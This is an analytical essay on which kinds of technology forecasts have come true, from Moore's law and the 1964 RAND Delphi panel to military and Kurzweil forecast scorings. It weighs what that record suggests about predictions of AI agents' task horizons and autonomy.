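# Which kinds of technology forecasts come true, and what that means for AI agents

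## Two kinds of forecast and how to tell whether they came true

A technology forecast states what machines will exist, what they will be able to do, and when. Governments, armies and companies plan by such forecasts, and enough old ones have passed their dates to check which kinds came true. A common view is that forecasts of ever smaller and cheaper electronics did well, while forecasts of machines that would soon act on their own in homes, in streets and on battlefields did badly. This matters for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, because much of what people expect of them is also a forecast about machines acting on their own.

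Two forecasts from the mid-1960s show the contrast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reported that the cost per component that year was lowest on chips with about 50 components. The number of components that minimized this cost had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

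In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) surveyed panels of experts instead. Working for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they sent out four rounds of questionnaires and showed the experts a summary of the answers between rounds. The automation panel expected widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection, and later "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots". The report lists the forecasts in order of their median date, with the robots before a machine able to score above 150 on an IQ test (1990), and the autopilots between that machine and a direct link from brain to computer (2010). So the median respondent expected household robots by about 1990 and self-steering cars between about 1990 and 2010.

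Moore's figure is a trend forecast. It extends a series of past measurements and doesn't depend on how anyone would use such a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies a count by 1,024, which takes 50 or 60 components to about 51,000 or 61,000, close to his figure.

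The prediction of a household robot is a capability forecast, which is a forecast that a machine will be able to do a named job by some date. Nobody in 1964 had a series of housework measurements to extend, so the panel answered from judgement. Moore made both kinds of forecast on the same page. He also wrote that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, portable communications equipment and "automatic controls for automobiles", but he gave no dates for these.

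The robot and the autopilot both have autonomy, which means doing a job without a person directing or rescuing the machine while it works. People often use "unmanned" for the same thing, but that word only means that nobody is on board. A car that someone steers from an office is unmanned but has no autonomy. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, rejects both words, and it objects to "autonomous" because the word hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. Some of that help is remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or unblock a machine when it meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE does not count this as driving, so a car that relies on it is still considered driverless, though it may have much less autonomy than the empty seat suggests.

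### What the popular contrast mixes together

Moore's chip and RAND's robot differ in three ways at once, and only one of them has to do with where the machine works.

The chip forecast predicts a quantity, so we can measure how far off it was. If chips had reached 50,000 components in 1975, they would have been 23 percent below Moore's forecast, which is a delay of only a few months when the number doubles every year. The robot forecast predicts that a machine will cross a threshold, which is harder to judge if the robot clears the table on most evenings but breaks a glass on the others. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on its reliability, or how often it completes its job without failure or rescue, and forecasters usually forgot to specify that quantity.

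A chip is also a component, while a household robot is a complete system. A chip maker could improve the chip and leave others to find a use for it. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay on the year 2000, describes robots that wash dishes, vacuum rugs, clean windows and cut the grass, then mentions a computer with a mechanical arm, already built, that could "see" a ball. The arm was a real achievement, but a robot that sees well still can't wash dishes if it grips badly.

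A closed environment is one that people have arranged for the machine. An open environment, such as a city street, is one where situations arise that nobody can list in advance or keep out. SAE International points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. Autonomy itself is therefore not new. SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to work in. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a particular military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

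These differences occur together in the famous cases, but not in every forecast. A review of old long-range forecasts by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy lists one from 1977 about the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000. That forecast gives a quantity, but for a complete machine that a person drives on open roads. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil set a threshold for a component when he wrote that chips with a three-dimensional structure would be common by 2009. John Rennie examined this forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

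| What the forecast names | Part or complete system | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Component | Hardly matters | Moore: 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 |
| Quantity | Complete system, human driver | Open | 27 to 29 miles per gallon for US cars in 2000, listed by Open Philanthropy |
| Threshold | Component | Hardly matters | Kurzweil's three-dimensional chips in common use by 2009, in IEEE Spectrum |
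| Threshold | Complete system, autonomous | Closed | "Automated rapid transit", from the RAND panel of Gordon and Helmer |
| Threshold | Complete system, autonomous | Open | Household robots and automobile autopilots, from the same panel |

The popular contrast compares the top row with the bottom one. If forecasts in the top row come true more often, we can't tell from that alone whether quantities are easier to forecast than thresholds, whether parts are easier than wholes, or whether open environments cause the difficulty. Comparing automated rapid transit with automobile autopilots is more informative, because both are complete systems that carry people without a driver, and the same experts predicted dates for both in the same exercise. The two systems differ mainly in their setting. But this is only one pair of forecasts, so it proves little.

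### Four meanings of "came true"

Even a clean comparison requires judging whether each forecast came true, which is also difficult. "It came true" can mean that a working prototype exists, that a product is on sale, that people widely use it, or that it arrived on time.

Suppose someone had forecast "driverless taxis by 2020". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who spent five years on self-driving at the carmaker Tesla, described the relevant history on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 a car from the company now called Waymo gave Karpathy what he called a perfect drive around Palo Alto. If a prototype is enough, the forecast came true years early. If the taxi must be a product on sale, that had happened by the time of the interview, when Karpathy said he rode in Waymo's cars all the time.

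The forecast was still false five years after its date if we judge it by wide use instead. Karpathy called the deployments "pretty minimal", and he takes self-driving to mean a world where people don't need a driving licence.

Whether a forecast came true on time is a separate test, which can be added to any of the others. The prototype was early, and wide use is late. For the product, the answer depends on the exact terms of the forecast, such as whether a service in one suburb counts and whether having an employee behind the wheel or opening a year late disqualifies it. SAE's numbered levels of driving automation don't settle these questions, because a manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests can confirm it.

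Realization means that the forecast event happened, whether or not on the forecast date. Timely success means that it happened within a set margin of that date. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) applied a standard like timely success to a famous list from 1967, looking for forecasts that were "good and timely". Overprediction means expecting something earlier than it comes, or more of it than comes, and underprediction means expecting it later or expecting less of it.

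Timeliness also depends on what the forecaster meant by the date. The RAND dates are years by which the respondent saw an even chance of the event. Even if an expert judged those odds perfectly, about half of the events would come after the date, so lateness in half the cases wouldn't show that the panel had forecast badly. The forecast horizon, the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about, also matters. It was ten years for Moore's chip and may have been as much as 26 for the household robots. Gordon and Helmer found that their experts disagreed more as the horizon grew, with the middle half of the answers about an event spanning roughly as many years as the event was away. Any difference in accuracy between a ten-year trend forecast and a robot forecast with a much longer horizon may therefore be partly due to the horizon.

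Forecasters can switch between the standards after the fact. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and declared 89 of them entirely correct by the end of that year. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. That makes 82 percent correct, or 94 percent with those 13 included, but Kurzweil did the scoring himself and had not yet published it item by item when Rennie wrote. He also applied different standards to different items. He argued that he had said only that displays built into eyeglasses would exist, not that they would be common. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were in common use, while Rennie found that they were a niche product.

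A loose enough reading can make a forecast true on the day someone makes it. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit in clothing. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's functions, then, according to IEEE Spectrum, computers had already disappeared in 2005, and some of the audience had the replacements in their pockets. The example also fits the popular contrast poorly, because Kurzweil was right about the trend towards smaller devices, and the dispute was over the threshold he predicted from it.

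Capability forecasts tend to be vaguer than trend forecasts. Open Philanthropy gives six old forecasts that are precise enough to check and five that are not. All six precise ones contain a number, such as a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000. Four of the five vague ones come from 1964. Three of those concern something that would be "available" or "in use", and the fourth is the RAND expectation that automation would have advanced to "many menial robot services" and beyond by 2000, where both "many" and "menial" are open to interpretation. Open Philanthropy chose these cases as illustrations, not as a sample, but they suggest that a scorer who throws out every uncheckable forecast will bias the results by removing more capability forecasts than trend forecasts. A scorer who keeps them has to guess what they meant.

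Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that could only happen gradually. Their clarification of one question shows how much the wording mattered. When they asked about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. They then added that comprehending meant only being able to respond to printed questions, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Some of this narrowing came from the method, since answers usually converged between rounds. But the typical range in this panel shrank to about three quarters of its original width, while the range for this question shrank to two fifths.

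### Why AI agents enter the comparison

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a choice by the developer, who can make the same model more or less independent of its user. An agent that stops to ask for approval may therefore be just as capable as one that does not.

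People compare agents with robots and driverless cars because all three have to complete a long series of steps, without human intervention, in surroundings their makers did not arrange. Karpathy made the comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast with production software in mind. He argued that where failure has serious consequences, getting from a demonstration to a product takes a long time, because going from 90 percent reliability to 99 takes as much work as reaching 90 did, and so does every further nine. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reported the interview under a headline that put working agents a decade away. That is a capability forecast, but "work" could mean a prototype, a product or wide use.

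The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving cars went into teaching them to perceive the world, while today's models already have a general understanding. He added that another copy of a program costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted the point about understanding. He also thought general software work was harder than driving in some ways, because driving is only one task.

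People also make both kinds of forecast about AI agents. Researchers track an agent's task time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. They measure that length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. Plotting time horizons by date and extending the curve gives a trend forecast, much like Moore's. A claim that agents will do an accountant's job by a certain year is a capability forecast about a complete system, often one working in an open environment.

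We need to know whether trend forecasts still come true more often when all forecasts are judged by the same standard and over similar time horizons. If they do, we also need to know whether that is because they predict a measured quantity, involve a simpler product or apply to a closed setting. The answers determine how useful a rising curve of task lengths is for predicting when an agent will do a whole job unaided.

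## Scored collections of old forecasts

Researchers have scored every item in several long lists of old forecasts. This is fairer than picking out famous hits and misses, but the results vary widely. One team found that 14 percent of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, while another rated its collection 76 percent accurate. Much of that difference comes from what the scorers counted as success, so comparing groups of forecasts within one study is more informative than comparing one study with another.

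### Information technology against everything else

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which names 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale (described in Muehlhauser 2017). A 1 meant a "truly remarkable prediction" that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. A 4 meant the forecast was wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

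A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is a strict rule. A forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth averaged 2.125 and failed. About 45 percent of the forecasts on the list passed.

About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The four rated lowest were human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

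Albright's explanation was that the costs of computing and communication were already falling steadily in 1967 while their capabilities rose, so forecasters could see where they were heading. This fits the idea that trends make forecasts reliable, but Kahn and Wiener's successes were not strictly trend forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, contains no quantity and is closer to a forecast of a capability that a trend made likely. The worst failures weren't about autonomous machines. The list therefore shows that forecasts about information technology did better, but not that autonomy made forecasts less reliable.

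Forecasts of weapons divide in a similar way. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, checked how well writers of the 1990s had foreseen the military technology of 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer and a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, which supplied the most statements. Ten senior civilian scientists from the Army scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), skipping subjects outside their expertise if they wished. Where the scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

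The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information (sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65.

To test this difference, Kott and Perconti counted every statement with a score of at least 0.5 as correct. That gave 36 of 38 for information and 30 of 43 for physical technology. If both groups were equally predictable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). When they required a score above 0.5, the counts fell to 32 and 27 and the probability rose to 0.035, which is weaker evidence of a difference but still significant at the 5% level.

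Both probabilities are probably too low because the test treats the statements as independent. Several of the sensing statements are versions of one idea, small unmanned aircraft that send pictures back to troops. Once that idea worked, a handful of forecasts came true together.

Contradictory forecasts also slightly lowered the physical group's average. They were in the lowest-scoring category, weapons aimed at visible targets, which scored 0.50 and has only nine statements. Two of the nine forecast a laser weapon on a combat aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, while two others, both from O'Hanlon, forecast that no ground or air platform would carry either weapon. If each contradictory pair earned one point in total, leaving out all four statements would raise the physical average only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

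### Unmanned machines on the military list

The information group includes miniature unmanned aircraft that track an enemy through a city, and an unmanned sensor that recognizes targets by itself. The physical group includes hydrogen fuel cells, lighter propellants and boring machines for underground facilities, none of which has to act on its own. The two groups therefore don't correspond to trends and robots.

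Kott and Perconti print the scores of some forecasts as examples, and those for unmanned machines were above the mean for the whole list. Eight assessors judged the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it a 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0, for an average of 0.84. Nine assessors judged the forecast of a robotic scout vehicle, and seven gave it a 1. Its average was 0.89. By contrast, the forecast of a tilt-rotor combat aircraft got no score above 0.5.

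The scoring standard explains much of this. A forecast counted as entirely true if a system in any technologically developed country had passed its qualification tests, was for sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti reasonably wanted to judge the technology alone, since whether an army fields a weapon in large numbers depends on wars and politics. But under this standard, one experimental scout vehicle anywhere in the developed world was enough, even if it was unreliable.

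It also only had to be unmanned, not autonomous. The scout forecast in the published list reads "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle", question mark included, so it isn't clear which the forecasters meant. The high scores are good evidence that unmanned ground machines existed by the time of the study, but little evidence about whether such a machine could scout a village without supervision.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, again puts the accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition. This is the same minimum as in the 2018 study, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. The 2018 study also used two looser definitions of accuracy. By the first, 81 percent of statements were accurate because they scored at least 0.5. By the second, 89 percent were accurate because they had pointed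 to a direction in which research had advanced and was still attracting funding, even if nobody had built the system.

### Trend analysis against expert opinion

Open Philanthropy commissioned a study that was much stricter about dates, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, and could verify 435 of them.

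A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon before or after the forecast date. A forecast made in 1964 for 1984 had a horizon of 20 years and so a margin of six, which meant the event had to happen between 1978 and 1990. If the event happened in 1970, or never happened, the forecast failed. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range.

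This rule can change whether a forecast counts as correct. Kahn and Wiener wrote in 1967 about the year 2000, so their margin would be about ten years. Albright's judges rated their forecast that business use of computers would become pervasive among the best on the list. Under this rule, the same forecast would fail if a scorer decided that it had already come true in 1985, because that is more than ten years early.

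Mullins sorted the forecasts by method. Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a measured series into the future, succeeded in 48 percent of 80 cases, compared with 16 percent of 61 for expert opinion. For most of the statistics, Mullins first removed 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years, which left 423 and raised both rates by one point. The table shows the five methods with the most forecasts after that removal. "Gaming and scenarios" means working out possible futures in detail, and "qualitative trend analysis" means judging the direction of a trend without a formula.

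| Method | Forecasts | Timely success | Happened at any time | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

The gap between quantitative trend analysis and expert opinion is far too large to explain by chance (P = 0.0001). The smaller average error of models compared with trend analysis is slight and could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

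But the methods came from different documents, so we can't tell whether the method or the document explains the difference in success rates. At least 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND study by Gordon and Helmer, so the low score may reflect that panel, or the subjects RAND asked about, rather than a general weakness of experts. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents. Forecasts in a NASA study of space technology succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent in a United Nations study of urban and rural populations and 20 percent in a study of world agriculture. Without the NASA study, the success rate for trend forecasts falls to 38 percent, the same as for models.

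Only 18 percent of forecasts about the economy came true, the lowest share for any subject, compared with 37 percent for technology and 41 percent for demographics. Economists have measured output and growth for decades, so a long series of measurements isn't enough to make a quantity predictable. However, only 10 percent of the economic forecasts used quantitative methods, and most of the rest came from scenarios or models, so their poor record is not a fair test of extrapolating past trends.

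### What the 1964 panel expected of machines

Mullins attached a table with a verdict on each forecast, so we can see how the RAND panel's statements about automation and communication fared.

| Forecast | Forecast date | When it happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal satellite relay system improves world communication | 1984 | 1969 | 15 years early |
| Automated libraries look up and reproduce material for researchers | 1984 | 1971 | 13 years early |
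| Automatic translation improves world communication | 1984 | 2009 | 25 years late |
| Sophisticated teaching machines are in general use | 1984 | Not by 2016 | Missed |
| Automation extends from services to some management decisions | 1984 | Not by 2015 | Missed |
| Automation covers many menial robot services and high-IQ machines | 2000 | Not by 2018 | Missed |

All six forecasts count as failures, though satellites and library networks came well before their forecast dates. Translation came very late, and the machines that were supposed to teach, manage and serve had not arrived when the analysts last checked. This mix of early, late and missing technologies is roughly what the popular contrast predicts, but a single success rate of 16 percent doesn't show it. Among all the panel's forecasts that did come true, the event came six years early on average.

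But the verdicts depend heavily on interpretation. For example, the panel expected automation of "some types of decision making at the management level", and the analysts looked for machines that made decisions at the top of a company. If they had counted routine decisions, such as when to reorder stock, they might have dated the event decades earlier.

The analysts rated the robot forecast "somewhat realized" and counted it as a failure. They defined a high-IQ machine as one that can start and finish complex tasks "unbidden by humans", but the panel's forecast did not require autonomy. The study's rules call for splitting a forecast with two parts. The analysts did not split this one, so they never scored the part about menial robot services separately. They last checked the forecast in 2018, before today's AI agents existed.

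The panel did badly on much else too. It expected a permanent moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. Limited budgets prevented these at least as much as limited technology did. The panel also underestimated population growth, forecasting 5.1 billion people in 2000, a figure the world passed in 1988. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's review of the study, that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, when there were already 7.8 billion at the time of writing. The panel was about 80 years out on a quantity that statisticians had measured for decades, so the difficulty of forecasting robots can't be the only reason for its poor record.

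### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contains forecasts for 2019, which other people scored. Stuart Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, recruited 34 volunteers to rate them, and listed the results in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*. The volunteers gave 3,078 ratings, an average of 91 each. About half of the ratings were "false" and another 15 percent "weakly false". About a quarter were "true" or "weakly true", and the rest were undecided.

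An earlier exercise by Armstrong had found that about half of the same book's forecasts for 2009 were right. Kurzweil had scored himself at 82 percent for that year, so the result depends greatly on who does the scoring. The drop from about half right for 2009 to about a quarter right for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil's accuracy fell as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty, though the forecasts for 2019 may just have been bolder.

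The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Forecasts about virtual reality hurt Kurzweil's record in particular. Virtual reality depends on displays and chips, which had been getting smaller and cheaper for decades, and it doesn't require a machine to act on its own. It still didn't spread as Kurzweil expected, which shows that a favourable hardware trend doesn't guarantee that a forecast about what people will do with the hardware will come true.

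Forecasts about remote work show a related problem. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place at a distance by 2019. That was false in 2019 but looked right in 2020, when the pandemic sent people home. Armstrong had told the assessors, who were working in 2020, to judge the forecasts against 2019. The technology barely changed between those two years, so the verdict depended on how people lived, whether by choice or necessity.

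The overall percentages mix statements about computing hardware with statements about society, work and leisure. They show that Kurzweil overpredicted by a wide margin, but we can't use them to determine whether forecasts about hardware did better than those about machines that act on their own.

### A result that goes the other way

The one study here that gives a result for autonomous machines as a group offers little support for the popular contrast. Fye and colleagues (2013) analysed about 300 forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, as part of a project for the US Department of Defense. Mullins was a co-author, and the 2018 study reused the method, including the 30 percent margin. Forecasts about computers were more accurate than the rest, which agrees with Albright and with the military scores. Forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies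 were also more accurate than the rest, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

The robotics result is important evidence because the other comparisons are indirect. Albright's weak fields included medicine and nuclear engineering, and the physical technologies on the military list ranged from fuel cells to guns. If autonomy made forecasts fail, the robotics group should have been among the worst. A loose standard on dates doesn't explain the result, since Fye and colleagues counted forecasts as failures if the event came much too early or much too late.

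One possible explanation is that these forecasts were easy to fulfil. Mullins illustrates the scoring rules with flying cars. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. If most of the robotics forecasts were only that a certain machine would exist, a prototype was enough to make them true. Prototypes of autonomous machines have often appeared long before reliable products, as the self-driving truck of 1986 did.

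The robotics forecasts may also have had shorter horizons. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones, so a group with many short-range forecasts would look more accurate whatever its subject. Or the forecasts may have been about factories and other closed environments, where autonomy was already well established. Comparing robotics forecasts with others of the same horizon, wording and setting would test these explanations. Until someone does that, the result should count against the claim that autonomous machines are especially hard to forecast.

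Robotics forecasts can also fail by setting a date that is too late, as one case in the 2018 data shows. In 1975, NASA forecast a development in autonomous or robotic technology for 1995, but the analysts concluded that it had already happened in 1961, 34 years before the forecast date. The forecast was one of the 12 that Mullins removed before the main analysis.

### How much survives the objections

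Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, reviewed such collections for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. One of the main reasons is vague wording, which can make even careful judges disagree. According to Muehlhauser, Albright's judges agreed most about forecasts with a plain meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

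This could have exaggerated the differences between the fields. Under Albright's rule, a forecast could rarely pass if even one or two judges thought it hadn't happened yet. Vague forecasts were therefore less likely to pass, even when most judges thought they had come true. If the forecasts about computers and communication were clearer than the others, some of their advantage came from their wording.

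Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which makes a success rate hard to judge. Kahn and Wiener, a partial exception, wrote that they would "probably agree" with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list. They gave a second list of less likely innovations, for which they would accept odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the items on the main list a higher probability. Only about 45 percent of those items passed, so they were extremely overconfident. If they were about equally confident in every field, they were overconfident mostly in fields other than computers and communication.

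The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were. One of NASA's successful forecasts was that between 1975 and 2000 the American space programme would send more data back to Earth than it had in 1974. Only a collapse of the programme would have made this false. A forecast that continues a strong trend can be almost certain to succeed, unlike a forecast of human hibernation, so trend forecasts may do better partly because they are easier. To find out, we would need to know what ordinary informed people expected at the time, or what a simple extrapolation would have predicted, and the scoring studies include neither.

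For comparison, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the event will happen within a 59-year window, with every year equally likely, but only 236 of the 423 events had happened at all. The allowed margin of error also grows with the horizon, so a random guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and 38 percent at 36 years. This may partly explain why forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse in this study than ten-year ones.

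The report concludes that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion scored 17 percent, below the rate for guessing. The test only failed to show that experts did worse than chance, which is not evidence that they did better. Open Philanthropy's review finds the random-guess models unconvincing in both this study and the one by Fye and colleagues.

Open Philanthropy's review adds that the 2018 study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which leads to odd verdicts on forecasts of quantities. In 1979 a group of mostly Western governments forecast that Japan would have 133 million people in 2000. It had 126.8 million, so the forecast was only about 5 percent too high. But because Japan's population never reached 133 million, the analysts recorded the forecast as "not realized at all", the same verdict as for the moon base. This scoring ignores how close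 a forecast came, so it may understate how well trend forecasts did.

None of these studies assigned methods or subjects to forecasters at random, so we can't tell from them what caused the differences. The finding that forecasts about information technology came true more often than forecasts about other subjects is better supported than the other findings. It appears in both Albright's list from 1967 and military forecasts from the 1990s, which had different authors and judges. Within each collection, the judges applied the same standard to both groups and the horizons were similar, so neither factor can explain the gap. Clearer wording and easier forecasts might still explain part of it.

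There is much less evidence for the claim about autonomy. The best support comes from a few of the RAND panel's forecasts, but whether those count as correct depends on how the analysts read words such as "high-IQ". The result of Fye and colleagues is evidence against the claim, as are the forecasts of unmanned guns and scouts, which scored well when a prototype was enough to count as success. A fair test of forecasts about autonomous machines would have to score the prototype, the reliable product and its wide use separately, each against its own forecast date.

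## How well measured trends predict

Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 came close. One success proves little, because many people have extrapolated trends and we mostly hear about the forecasts that came true. But ten years later Moore worked out where the growth had come from, and economists have also tested the same kind of forecast on dozens of other technologies, including solar panels, acrylic fibre and beer.

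### Where the doubling came from

Moore based his 1965 forecast on costs. A chip maker pays about the same to process a piece of silicon however many components are on it, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a fuller chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. As components are added, the cost of each one therefore falls and then rises, and the number of components that gave the lowest cost was roughly doubling every year. Moore also checked that his forecast was physically possible. With the precision manufacturers already had, 250,000 components would fit in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

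Moore had co-founded the chip maker Intel by the time he made his second forecast, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). In that paper he split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. The count had doubled yearly for sixteen years, which multiplied it by about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on insulation and wiring.

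Moore saw no reason for the first two causes to slow down, but the gains from cleverness were limited, because designers can't fill the surface any further once working parts cover all of it. He expected one more factor of four from it, and concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

Moore's forecast was better than simply extending the trend because he gave a reason growth would slow, but he expected the slowdown too late. Mollick (2006) explains in the history *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep the fast doubling going for a few more years. Natural background radiation disrupted these memories and they failed as a product, so growth slowed almost at once. By the late 1970s the number of components on a chip was doubling about every two years, as Moore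 had forecast, but chips held fewer components than he had expected.

Mollick also argues that Moore's law looks so accurate because people kept changing it. In 1965 it described the chips with the cheapest components, and in 1975 it described the most complex chips on the market. Later writers applied it to memory chips, then to processors and their speed. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling about every 26 months, which was steady but much slower than the yearly doubling of 1965. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Gropp notes in *Lecture 15*, a university lecture, that the original version, at constant cost, stopped being true years ago.

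### Why smaller transistors were also faster

If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, four transistors fit where there was one, and each can switch about twice as fast. The power each one uses is proportional to the product of its capacitance (now half), the square of its voltage (now a quarter) and its switching speed (now double), so it falls to ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of what it was. The four new transistors together therefore give off the same heat as the old one.

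Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the full rule about a decade later. The rule held for about thirty years, during which chip makers got extra speed as a by-product of making circuits smaller.

The industry also worked to keep the trend going. Gropp dates its roadmaps, which set out future trends and requirements, to the early 1990s. Mollick describes companies building their production schedules around Moore's law. Luu, a software engineer who has reviewed the records of famous futurists, recalls chip makers racing to beat the roadmap, which for a while made progress look faster than exponential. In those years the law was partly a plan, so its success is weaker evidence about forecasting. This objection applies less to the success of 1975, because Moore told Mollick that even after his second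 forecast he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it.

### Improvement with time and with production

Economists now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Theodore Wright proposed an older rival, Wright's law, for aeroplanes in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Moore's law is c = c₀e^(−at), where t is the time in years, and Wright's law is c = c₁x^(−b), where x is cumulative production. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x lowers the cost by 20 percent.

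If cost depends only on the date, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them. But if cost depends on production, somebody has to buy the expensive early panels first.

The two laws are hard to tell apart in the historical record. As the researcher Sahal pointed out, when production grows by a constant percentage a year, every doubling takes the same time, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. For example, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that vehicle battery packs get 28 percent cheaper with each doubling and that production grows by 60 percent a year. At that rate production doubles about every 18 months, so the price falls by about 20 percent a year, and both laws give the same forecast.

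Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production give different results when production growth changes. If battery production kept growing by 60 percent a year until 2050, it would multiply about 200,000-fold, and packs that cost $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 would cost less than a dollar. The paper's projection for 2050 is $27, which requires production to double only four times.

Anyone who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production, and that can be the harder part. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that the cost per kilogram fell by 21 percent with each doubling of the total payload sent to orbit. The cost was $3,868 in 2025. If payload keeps growing as it has since 2010, they expect it to fall to $300 by 2040. Under their most cautious forecast of payload, the cost falls by only 75 percent,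 to nearly $1,000. When they tested the method as if it were 2015, it predicted too little progress. This was hard to get right because the amount of payload grew by 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31 percent a year after that.

Forecasters also have to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, compares reasonable ways of grouping designs, regions and parts of the plant. It concludes that the choice of grouping can change the forecast substantially, even when the assumed learning rate stays the same.

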